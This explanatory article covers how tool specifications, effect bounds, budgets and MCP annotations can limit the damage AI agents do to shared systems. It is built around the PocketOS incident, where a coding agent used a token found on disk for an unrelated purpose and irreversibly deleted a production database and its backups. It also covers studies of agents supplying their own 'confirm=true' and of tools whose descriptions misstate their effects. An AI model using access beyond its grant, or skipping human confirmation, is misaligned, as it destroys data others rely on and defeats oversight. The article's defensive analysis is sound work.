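# Interface specifications that limit the unintended side effects of AI agents on shared tools and systems

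## What is an interface specification, and what is an unintended side effect?

An interface specification states, in a fixed format or in logic, what a caller may ask a software tool to do and what the tool may do in response. Programmers have long written these specifications so that one program can rely on another without anyone having to read the other's code. They now matter for safety because AI models make many of the requests, on systems that other people depend on, and some of those requests have destroyed things that nobody wanted destroyed. How much a specification can limit that damage depends on what it covers and whether anything enforces it.

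An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and makes tool calls in a loop to carry out a task. A tool call is a request to an outside program, with arguments, that may read or change something, such as by running a query or deleting a file. The model receives the result and chooses the next call until it finishes or reaches a limit. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a very simple agent with three tools, which ran a statement in the database's own language, listed the names of the objects stored there, and submitted a report. The researchers capped each trial at 15 turns of the model and ten minutes. They also withheld a shell, the command line from which a program can start other programs, because it would have let the agent bypass the three tools. Coding agents in everyday use often have a shell, which matters in the case below.

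A shared resource is data, an account, a service or a machine that someone besides the agent also relies on. Agents usually reach such resources through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Many now also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools. A service that supports MCP publishes a list of tools, with a description of each and the format of its arguments, and the model chooses which to call. Tool authors can add labels, such as one marking a tool as read-only, but these labels may be wrong.

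### Contracts between programs

The vocabulary for describing what a call requires and what it does comes largely from design by contract, a method that Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s along with the programming language Eiffel. Meyer built on a logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969. In its usual modern notation, {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P holds before command C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards.

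A bank transfer, for example, moves an amount *a* from account A to a different account B. The precondition is that *a* is greater than zero and no greater than A's balance. The postcondition is that A's balance has fallen by *a* and B's has risen by *a*. Meyer's contracts also contain invariants, which are conditions that hold before and after every operation. For the bank, one invariant might be that no account has a negative balance.

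Meyer called this arrangement a contract because it divides obligations between the caller and the tool. The caller must make the precondition true, and the tool must make the postcondition true only if the caller has done so. A contract does not stop a bad call by itself. A tool may check the precondition and refuse the call, or it may run without checking, so one has to find out whether something enforces a given contract. A bank transfer tool that moved the money correctly and then emptied account C would also satisfy every condition above. Ruling this out requires a frame condition, a statement of what a call leaves unchanged.

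In ordinary software, a programmer reads the contract, writes the calling code to respect it and tests the result before anyone uses it. Nobody does this for an agent's individual calls. The model produces each call as it works, from the task, the results so far and whatever documentation it has, so the agent meets the caller's side of the contract only if the model gets every call right.

Most specifications in use also state far less than Meyer's. Railway is a company that hosts applications and databases. *Public API*, its guide to sending it requests, states that "the schema is the contract". A schema lists the available operations and the types of their arguments and results. To delete a storage volume (in effect, a disk that Railway runs for the customer), a program calls the volumeDelete operation with the volume's identifier and gets back the value "true". Those types are the same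 whether the volume is empty or holds a company's only database.

### Three meanings of "side effect"

To a programmer, a side effect is any change that a call makes beyond returning a value. Railway uses the term this way when it tells developers that they can safely repeat read requests, which "have no side effects". Deleting a volume is a side effect in this sense, even when the customer asked for it. A second usage covers only changes that the task did not need, such as a leftover temporary file or an altered setting, and many of these changes are harmless. A third usage covers only changes that harm someone else who uses the same resource.

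From here on, an unintended side effect is a change that an agent causes, that its task did not call for, and that the people affected did not want. The forgotten temporary file is therefore not an unintended side effect if nobody minds it. Harm to the agent's own user counts as much as harm to a stranger. The definition leaves out what the model intended because a model's intentions are hard to establish, as the agent's account of itself in the case below will show.

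*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, gives an example of an unintended side effect. A developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent edited configuration files for Terraform, a program that alters cloud infrastructure to match such files, and the edits caused Terraform to replace the "user pool" in which Amazon's Cognito service keeps an application's accounts. According to the developer, this destroyed existing user data, and the agent's later edits would have deleted the pool again. The agent was working on the assigned task throughout, and the accounts were lost because of how it changed the login.

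Deliberate misuse is a different problem, because someone who orders an agent to wipe a rival's server, or who hides instructions in a web page for the agent to follow, wants the damage and will look for anything the specification does not forbid. The same limit may well stop both accidents and attacks, but showing that it is adequate against accidents does not show that it is adequate against an adversary. The definition also excludes the case of a user who tells an agent to delete a table that another team needs, because the fault there lies in the instruction.

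### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. When it found that a credential did not match, it searched for an API token, a string of characters that proves to a service that a request has an account holder's authority. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it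 to send Railway a single volumeDelete request for the volume that held the production data. Crane put the time at nine seconds and said that, as far as he could tell, the volume's backups were deleted too.

The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Probably few of the people who depended on that volume knew it existed. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories held by Stripe, a payment processor. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, so its newest customers were missing from its database but still existed in Stripe, which went on billing them. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring losses of this kind, classes the event as PocketOS's own loss, with possible exposure to claims from its customers.

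Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. The request carried a valid token, and the API executed it as it would have for an automated deployment script. A customer who deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway's website for human users, had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Over the API, the same deletion was immediate and irreversible. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who described the API route as a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay.

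Railway's staff knew about the difference before the incident. On 13 April, in *Postgress volume lost*, a customer posting as antjanlaban reported deleting the wrong volume with the same call and did not mention an agent. An employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, and quoted the warning in Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* that the call permanently deletes the volume and all its data. The warning was accurate but did not mention backups. Railway's *Backups* covers those in a list of caveats at the end, which includes the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Someone who read both pages could have predicted what volumeDelete would do to PocketOS, but neither page prevented the call.

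Railway then changed the API. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted over the API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delayed the deletion of their backups. The wording of the replies seems not to have been updated to match. In a later forum post, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer complains that the API returns "true" and the command-line tool reports the volume as deleted, while the volume is still there. A delayed deletion would look like this to a customer. An accurate postcondition would be that the volume is scheduled for deletion and that the customer can restore it until a stated time.

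### Where the accounts differ

Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that PocketOS had its data back, and Cooper told Leib that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Some later accounts miss this, including *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), published in August, which describes the backups as unrecoverable. That was a reasonable reading of Crane's first post, which he wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion, when he still had no answer from Railway. According to Abdelwahab, the call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite. He does not specify which set the staff restored. Either way, the recovery depended on people at Railway and on copies that PocketOS could not reach through the API.

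The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that its authority is unlimited. Railway's documentation contradicts this. Besides account tokens, which give access to everything the customer owns, Railway offers workspace tokens and project tokens, and a project token works only in a single environment. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS's token had account-wide scope, the broadest available, and concedes that Railway's token-creation process made this the easiest kind to create. Crane was partly right, though, because the three kinds of token, as Railway describes them, limit only where an operation can be performed, not which operations are allowed. When a customer posting as dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to give to an agent, the accepted answer on the forum was that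 Railway has none.

Why the agent made the call is much less certain. When Crane asked, it wrote what he called a confession, saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated its rules. This explanation deserves less weight than Darren Guccione, chief executive of the security firm Keeper Security, gave it when he called it "revealing" in comments to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. The model wrote it after the event, in reply to a question from the injured party, and a language model can produce a fluent and contrite explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the call. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised caution for the same reason, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the public account neither reconstructed nor audited the instructions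 that reached the agent. Abdelwahab's version, in which the agent judged deletion a reasonable step towards a fix, is also an inference. The firmest evidence is the request itself, which Crane and Railway print in the same form.

The rule the agent confessed to breaking forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the call, although any sensible person would have understood that the same caution applied.

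Crane concluded that instructions in a prompt are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits have to be in the API and its tokens. He proposes that the API require the caller to type the volume's name, but an agent that can look up the name can also type it. Another of his proposals, approval by text message to a person's phone, would be harder to get around. A token confined to staging would presumably have kept the agent out of production. But PocketOS needed a token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the production system, even a project token for that environment might have allowed the agent to delete its volumes. Railway now steers agents towards its MCP server, where Abdelwahab believes that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". But the PocketOS agent bypassed that server and sent its request straight to the API, using a token it had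 found on disk, so restricting the server's tools would not have stopped it. Even with the 48-hour delay that Railway has since added, the API accepts the same request, and only what happens afterwards is different.

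## What can a specification say about a tool's effects?

A service could specify much more about deleting a volume than Railway's schema does, and each addition would rule out some outcome that the specification would allow without it. Suppose a customer with twenty volumes wants an agent to delete one of them, v, which holds old test data. Assume for now that the tool behaves as specified and that any call the specification forbids is refused.

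### The form of the call

MCP describes a tool's arguments in JSON Schema, a standard format for declaring what a piece of structured data must look like. A schema for the deletion might be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "volumeId": { "type": "string" } },
  "required": ["volumeId"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This excludes malformed calls, such as one with no identifier or one with an extra argument that the model has invented, but it accepts the identifier of any of the twenty volumes.

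Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, ran a small test of how much a schema helps. They gave a model faults to diagnose in a simulated software system, with tools for searching logs, reading files and applying patches. The model got tool descriptions in ordinary prose in one condition, JSON Schemas in a second, and the same schemas plus error messages that identified the faulty field in a third. They generated all the descriptions from one master version, so the descriptions differed in format but not in content. They used eight tasks, limits of 3, 5, 8 and 12 steps, and three random seeds. The model was Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters and is far smaller than the models in commercial coding agents. They excluded 12 of the 288 runs because the model timed out.

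The model made an average of 5.39 invalid calls per run with prose descriptions and 3.72 with schemas. Valid calls that were wrong or useless for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03, partly because only calls that passed the schema could be counted this way, and more calls passed when the model had schemas. The two kinds of bad call total 6.32 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas. The step limits average seven, so the model wasted nearly all its steps in both cases. It solved no task in any condition, and the better error messages did not change these averages.

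A pilot this small can show that schemas change the kind of mistake a very weak model makes, but not whether they help a model that can do the work. Sigdel and Baral also didn't measure damage, since their category of wrong choices is mostly pointless calls, such as repeating a search.

Pelov (2026) argues in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces* that declaring types is not enough to make a contract. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper he submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not itself a standard, it expires in January 2027, and it "deliberately proposes no mechanism". Pelov points out that an MCP tool may declare only that its input is an object, which admits almost anything, and that a client cannot tell whether a missing detail means "not applicable" or "unspecified". He asks whether services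 should be able to declare a "bounded capability", an operation whose inputs, outputs and errors are all covered by schemas under a checkable contract. He adds that "bounded" would describe the interface and not the side effects, so a volumeDelete operation that fully met his definition could still delete a production database.

### Labels and conditions

The simplest statement about a tool's effects is a label. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives every tool one of four labels. A PURE tool computes its result from its arguments alone, and a READ tool reads the system's state without changing it. A WRITE tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a DESTRUCTIVE tool makes a change that nobody can undo. In April, volumeDelete was DESTRUCTIVE. An operator can withhold all DESTRUCTIVE tools during a job that only requires reading, so the agent cannot delete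 a volume through its tools by mistake. This is roughly the read-only access that a Railway customer asked for and could not get.

Each tool has one label, even though the damage a call does depends on its arguments. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes how attackers can leave an authorised "send report" call in place and change only the recipient. An agent can also choose the wrong argument by mistake, and the label is the same whether it deletes v or the production volume. The four labels also don't account for time. Railway now lets customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, so volumeDelete is a WRITE during that period and DESTRUCTIVE afterwards.

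To separate v from the production volume, the specification needs a precondition. Write V for the set of volumes before the call and V′ for the set afterwards:

{ v ∈ V, v is in staging, no service uses v } volumeDelete(v) { v ∉ V′ }

The precondition rules out deleting production volumes and any staging volume that a running service still needs. The postcondition rules out a false success, in which the tool returns "true" but the volume is still there.

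*ToolGate* (2026) attaches contracts of this form to agents' tools. The system keeps a record of facts it has verified, and the agent can call a tool only if the record satisfies the tool's precondition. The check is therefore reliable only if the record is accurate. If a colleague has moved v into production since the system last checked, the old entry will still satisfy "v is in staging". This is a particular risk with shared resources, which other people change without telling the agent.

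A contract in Hoare's notation also covers only calls that finish. If the connection drops halfway through a call, the agent has to find out whether v is gone before trying again. Pelov notes that MCP gives tools no field for declaring partial success or side effects that have already happened. The error arrives as text that the model has to interpret.

### What stays the same

The postcondition "volume v no longer exists" constrains only v, so it is also true if all twenty volumes are gone. It allows 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible sets of survivors among the other nineteen, and the customer wants only the one that includes them all. A specification can usually state briefly what an action changes, but the list of what the action leaves unchanged has no obvious end. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969, when they were working out how an AI system could reason in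 logic about its actions.

The customer's service could add nineteen clauses, one for each remaining volume, but it would also need clauses for the volumes' names, sizes and owners, and for the account's domains, tokens and bills. A service with 30 operations and 40 kinds of record would need up to 1,200 statements to specify what each operation does to each kind.

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, took up the problem for ordinary software. They showed that preconditions and postconditions become long and hard to maintain because they offer no direct way to express that a procedure changes only what it has to. Their remedy, which they adapted from AI research, turns the statement round. For each kind of thing, the specifier lists the operations that can change it. For volumes this might be a single sentence:

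if w ∈ V and w ∉ V′, then the call was volumeDelete(w)

Under this sentence, a call to volumeDelete(v) cannot remove any volume except v. The service with 30 operations now needs about 40 such sentences. When a developer adds an operation that deletes a whole project and its volumes, the sentence about volumes becomes false. The developer then has to amend it, which is a reminder to think about what else the new operation removes.

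The Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for writing contracts on Java programs, attaches the frame condition to the operation instead. The "assignable" clause in JML, for which "modifies" is a synonym, lists the locations that a method may assign to. Everything else that existed before the call has to keep its value. In that style, the deletion becomes:

```
requires  v exists, v is in staging, no service uses v
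modifies  v
ensures   v no longer exists
```

The clause rules out the loss of the other nineteen volumes. However, JML exempts locations that a method creates while it runs, so a deletion tool with an equivalent clause could create a hundred new volumes and bill the customer for them without breaking its contract.

What an omission means depends on the notation. *Contract2Tool* (2026) models its descriptions of agents' tools on STRIPS, a planning formalism from the early 1970s that describes an action by the conditions it needs and the effects it has. In STRIPS, anything not listed as an effect stays the same. In a full JML specification, by contrast, leaving out the assignable clause means the method may change anything. Forgetting an effect therefore makes a STRIPS description false, while forgetting the JML clause only leaves the method's changes unrestricted.

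### Backups on the same volume

Suppose a volume's backups are stored on the volume itself, which is how Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* describes Railway's arrangement. The clause "modifies v" then allows one call to delete the data and every backup. The tool still satisfies its contract because the other nineteen volumes are unchanged. This may not matter for old test data, but the same contract applies to any staging volume that meets the precondition, including one that holds a month of somebody's work.

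Planning researchers call this the ramification problem. An action can have indirect effects that its description omits, because facts about the world depend on one another (a backup lasts only as long as the disk that holds it). JML partly addresses this with data groups, which are named collections of locations. Permission to change a group covers everything in it. "v" would then include the backups only if the author had placed them in v's group, which JML does not do automatically.

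The author can instead treat the backups as separate from the live data and write "modifies the live data of v". This rules out a call that destroys both. But if the backups are on a disk that the call erases, the new clause is false until the service stores them elsewhere. An easier fix is to add to the precondition that a usable copy of v exists on another volume. The service can check this when the call arrives and refuse the call if there is no copy.

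### Kinds of change

A frame condition limits where a call may make changes but not what sort of change it may make. Suppose that each deletion should add a line to the account's audit log. The log then has to appear in the "modifies" clause, and a tool that wiped the log would satisfy the clause too. An effect type closes this gap by pairing each region with a kind of change:

volumeDelete(v) : { delete data(v), delete backups(v), append log }

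A tool that erases the log now breaks its specification. The letter v stands for the volume the caller specifies, so the permission to delete covers only that volume. John Lucassen and David Gifford developed effect systems of this kind for programming languages in the 1980s. Because effects combine, a checker can work out the possible effects of a whole script from those of its parts before anyone runs it.

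*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses the idea for agents that write programs in Haskell, a language whose types can restrict effects. If the developer asks for a plain integer, the agent's program may compute one and do nothing else. The paper's bibliography agent is allowed three operations, which it uses to fetch papers from DBLP, an index of computer science publications, and append entries to a file. Another type lets the agent append only entries that came from DBLP.

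*Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a simpler specification, in which each tool declares one footprint for what it reads and another for what it writes. According to the paper, annotating a tool takes one label, one flag and one footprint pattern. A program can use the footprints to prove that two calls do not interfere and so may run in the same turn.

### Sound bounds and useful ones

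Each of these declarations sets a bound on what a call can do. The bound is sound if the declared set of possible effects contains every effect the call can have. In symbols, for every state s that satisfies the precondition:

Effects(call, s) ⊆ Declared(call)

If the backups are stored on v, the set { delete data(v), append log } is an unsound bound, because the call also deletes the backups. A single test can prove a bound unsound by revealing an undeclared effect, but passing tests cannot prove it sound, because the next call may start from an untested state.

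If a service declares that every tool may change anything, that bound is sound, because no tool can exceed it, but it is also useless. *λ_A* (2026), a formal model of how agents fit together, comes close to this in a proposal for future work, where every tool call has the single effect "io", for input and output. This would let developers swap real calls for simulated ones in tests, which is the paper's purpose, but it would not help anyone limit damage. Listing the volumes and deleting them would both count as "io", so a rule that forbade the deletion would also forbid the listing. Tools that run whatever command the agent writes, such as a shell, have the same problem, because the only sound bound on the tool as a whole is everything that its credentials and environment permit.

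One way to tighten a bound without making it unsound is to add a precondition. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a tool by a relation D(i, s, s′), which holds if input i may take the system from state s to state s′. A precondition Pre removes the transitions that start from a forbidden state:

D_restricted(i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′)

Adding a precondition doesn't change D for the permitted states, so if D covered everything the tool could do from those states, it still does. With the precondition "v is in staging", the bound on volumeDelete no longer includes the loss of a production volume. But the precondition doesn't change the tool's code, so if a call from a forbidden state gets through, the production volume is still lost.

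### Rules over several calls

Contracts on single calls leave a loophole that an agent could find without ill intent. The precondition for deleting v is that no service uses it. An agent whose delete call is refused for this reason can detach v from its service, which may well be permitted, and try again. The detach call and the second delete call both satisfy their contracts, but the service still loses its data.

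A trace is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results. A rule over traces can forbid the sequence:

an agent that has detached v may not delete v; and before any deletion of v, an export of v to another volume must have succeeded, with no write to v since

The first half rules out detaching the volume as a workaround, and the second rules out relying on a week-old backup that lacks all later changes. A precondition could express the same limits if the service kept the relevant history as part of its state, but few services record which agent detached a volume and why.

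*ETAS* (2026) presents a programming language for agents in which developers write rules of this kind, restricting which effects a program may request and in what order. The compiler checks what it can before the program runs and leaves the rest to a monitor that checks calls as the agent makes them. ETAS also keeps a record of a request when other code changes what the request does. If a developer makes every deletion take effect 48 hours later, the program's summary still lists a request to delete, and rules about deletions still apply. The paper reports no mismatches between expected and actual enforcement in its tests, but those tests used compiler examples and coding scenarios written in ETAS itself, so they give little indication of how well the rules would work with an agent that can open a shell.

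### Budgets

A budget limits how much an agent may do. If an agent may delete at most three volumes per task, it cannot delete every staging volume in the account, even though each deletion on its own would meet the contract. JML already has clauses that limit the memory and time a method may use. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) extends this to agents, with limits on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), calls to outside services, running time and money. It begins with a report of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

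Their most useful rule concerns agents that pass work on to other agents. The shares given to subtasks may not add up to more than the parent's budget:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

If a parent agent is allowed three deletions and gives two to one helper, it has at most one left to give another. Without this rule, it could give all three to each of ten helpers, which could then make thirty deletions in total.

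Ye and Tan tried the rule on 50 research topics, each with a team of three agents, and found no violations in how the system divided the budget. One agent still used 56,000 tokens, though its share was 40,000, before the monitor halted it. The monitor can't tell how many tokens a model call has used until the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't shorten the current one.

In another experiment, on 70 programming problems, agents with budgets used 90% fewer tokens than agents without them. They solved 52.9% of the problems, against 60.0% without budgets, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The token ceiling probably accounted for little of the saving, since agents with budgets averaged 3,461 tokens against a ceiling of 50,000. Most of the saving presumably came from other differences. Agents with budgets could revise their code for at most three rounds instead of six,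 and their prompts showed how much of the budget remained.

A limit on deletions is easier to enforce than a limit on tokens. If the limit is three, for example, a monitor can recognise a fourth deletion before it passes the call on. But a count treats all storage volumes as equal. PocketOS lost its database to a single call, which any limit that allowed at least one deletion would have let through.

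## Do tools describe their own effects truthfully?

Limiting a tool's declared effects does not prevent effects that its author left out of the declaration. Fidelity is how closely a tool's specification matches what the tool does. In MCP, a tool's publisher supplies both the declaration and the code, but the protocol does not compare them, and the model is given only the declaration.

### MCP's four hints

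Since March 2025, MCP has let the author of a server (a program that offers tools) attach labels called annotations to each tool. Four of these annotations describe the tool's behaviour. If the author omits one, the client (the application the model runs in) should assume its default value.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
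| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something and not only add to it | true | Warn the user before the call |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

Accurate hints would mark volumeDelete as destructive, and also as idempotent because deleting the same volume twice has the same effect as deleting it once. In these hints, "destructive" means the opposite of "additive" rather than irreversible. Sending an email only adds a message, so an honest author might mark an email tool as non-destructive even though an agent can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer.

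Each hint defaults to the worst case, so a client that honours the defaults learns something new only when a hint marks a tool as safer than the default. Careless or dishonest authors are most likely to get these hints wrong. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

This rule was a compromise. MCP's maintainers recounted the debate in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. During review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title, which is only a display name. In the end, the specification called the annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

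The post agrees with Hosmer about the read-only hint, because skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the client believes the hint, but it considers a title useful from any server. It also concedes that most clients treat any server the user has installed as trusted. The rule about untrusted servers therefore has little effect in practice. Even a trustworthy server's hints may be out of date.

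For new proposals, the maintainers distinguish hints from contracts: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." They use "contract" only for something enforced, which is narrower than Meyer's sense. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, they want the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime to provide the guarantee. The existing read-only hint fits this test poorly, since its main use is to skip a safeguard. The maintainers advise client developers to use hints for convenience and to rely on controls such as sandboxes, which confine what a program can reach, for safety guarantees.

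Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March, including one by GitHub and OpenAI for labels on trust and sensitive data. The next revision of the specification went live on 28 July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to tool annotations. The revision does let tool authors use any JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword, so they can restrict a tool's arguments, though not its effects, more precisely.

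### What servers declare

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the hints that public servers provide. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They left out about half because these had no remote address and they would have had to run the code themselves. They asked the other 9,234 servers for their lists of tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, 98,291 in total, and almost all the rest failed to connect or timed out.

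Hint coverage depends heavily on a single publisher, listed as io.github.pipeworx-io, which accounts for 45.0% of the tools and sets all four hints on every one. Across all tools, 74.0% have at least one hint and 61.7% have all four. Without that publisher, the figures fall to 52.8% and 30.3%. The most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) appears on 39.9% of all tools but on only 7.3% of the tools from other publishers. Trofimov and Novikov call this combination the publisher's template and caution that the presence of a hint is weak evidence that anyone chose it.

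The destructiveness hint is present on 65.8% of tools, but most of these are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructiveness hint that applies, and 3.1% have one that marks the tool as destructive. Removing the large publisher hardly changes either figure. Read-only tools don't need the hint, however, and at most 47.2% of tools lack a read-only mark, so the hint covers at least 27% of the tools it could apply to. A client that follows the defaults will treat the rest of those tools as destructive.

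Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so their census cannot show whether any hint is true. A tool marked read-only may delete files, and an unmarked one may delete only files that have a backup. The census also counts every tool equally, regardless of how often agents call it. The servers it leaves out include those that run on a user's own machine, where a wrong hint could cause the user to lose files. Even accurate hints would not specify how to undo a call.

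### Descriptions compared with code

To find out whether declarations are true, someone has to look at what the tools do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of thousands of tools with their source code. They count a tool as inconsistent if either of these conditions holds:

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act  or  Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim

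Φ is the tool's purpose and Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings, and each has two versions, one as described and one as implemented in the code. The second condition means that the description is an unsound bound on the tool's effects, so the tool can have effects that the description leaves out.

Shi and colleagues divide undeclared effects into three classes. The first is a lasting change to the system. For example, one tool is described as saving generated code to a file, but it also changes the file's permissions. The second is a data leak, as when a tool described as converting a "local PDF file" uploads it to an outside service. The third is heavy use of resources. Their example is a tool that returns a document's text but also leaves an intermediate file on the disk.

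Four further classes cover tools whose function differs from their description, and some of these tools also cause unwanted changes. According to its description, one tool for a trading exchange prompts the user to approve each order, but its code submits the order immediately. Another is described as running database queries "safely", but it runs any statement it receives and commits the result. Both mismatches could arise without dishonesty, since developers sometimes change the code and forget to update the description.

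Their program, DCIChecker, first collects the function that a tool call runs, the local functions it calls, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt is used to decide. The wording of the question made a large difference. On the pairs the researchers also checked by hand, asking only the first question found 47% of the real mismatches. Asking only the second found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch.

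Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. Another 2,170 tools had no description to check, and excluding them raises the rate to 11.2%. Just 183 servers accounted for 60% of the flagged tools. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the flagged tools, or about 470 tools, which is 2.5% of the total.

DCIChecker probably misses more mismatches than its reported 97% catch rate suggests. The researchers based that rate on a manual check of 400 tools, 200 that it had flagged and 200 that it had cleared, which found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. But the full set has about eight cleared tools for every flagged one, so misses make up a larger share of the mismatches there. If 5 in every 200 cleared tools have a mismatch, DCIChecker missed about 380 mismatches and caught roughly 83%, and about 13% of described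 tools have a mismatch. Both percentages are rough because they are extrapolated from only five misses.

The study covers the text the model reads (each tool's name, schema and description). It does not test the four hints, so it cannot fill the gap the census left.

### Who asks before a destructive call

A person could still stop a harmful call if the client or server requested confirmation first. A client can show a prompt before it passes a call on, and a server can use a feature called elicitation to send the user a question through the client. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, studied the source code of both clients and servers. They call a tool destructive if a call can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, which is broader than MCP's usage.

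On the server side, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry. Two language models classified 366 tools, a third settled disagreements, and 269 tools were judged destructive. Two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation in 58. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). About 70% have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive label, and 20% have only the label. The 90% estimate relies partly on a close reading of only 40 repositories. The researchers added this reading because their software had missed most of the destructive tools in those repositories.

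In another 8.9% of tools, the model can supply the confirmation itself, for example by adding "confirm=true" to the call. This is a weak safeguard: in trials on a test server, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the flag in its first deletion request in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested confirmation and without consulting the user. Only 0.5% of destructive tools will not run unless a person has approved, and 0.2% request approval when possible and otherwise run without it.

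Clients rarely make up for this. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source products (25 applications and 16 toolkits for building agents) handle an ordinary tool call under default settings. Thirty-two of them, including all the toolkits, don't ask for approval, while seven do. In 39 of the 41, marking a tool as destructive makes no difference, because the products that prompt do so anyway and the others ignore the hint. Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, used annotations to decide whether to prompt.

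Some of these gaps arise because each side relies on the other. A server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default on the grounds that clients "gate destructive tool calls themselves". When Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs would run the tool without human approval. The figure depends heavily on which applications are included, and drops to 47.5% when seven closed-source products, among them Claude Code and Cursor, are added. The researchers took the behaviour of these seven from documentation. Both figures count each pair equally, regardless of how often it is used, so neither measures the proportion of destructive calls that go unapproved.

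The researchers also calculated what would happen if every client prompted for any tool without a read-only or non-destructive label. The unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Hints would then be useful even though few tool authors write them, because a missing hint would trigger a prompt. But users would see many more prompts and might stop reading them. For tools that the software flagged but that turned out to be harmless, the share of pairs in which the user must respond to a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

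The remaining 5.4% are tools that the researchers consider destructive, that lack their own confirmation, and whose authors marked them as safe. This figure is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring false hints. When the researchers include the destructive tools that their software missed, the share is at least 10.6% across all 41 products. Not all of these authors were wrong by MCP's standard, since Yao and colleagues classify a tool that sends email as destructive, but it is arguably additive under the specification.

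### Effects derived from the code

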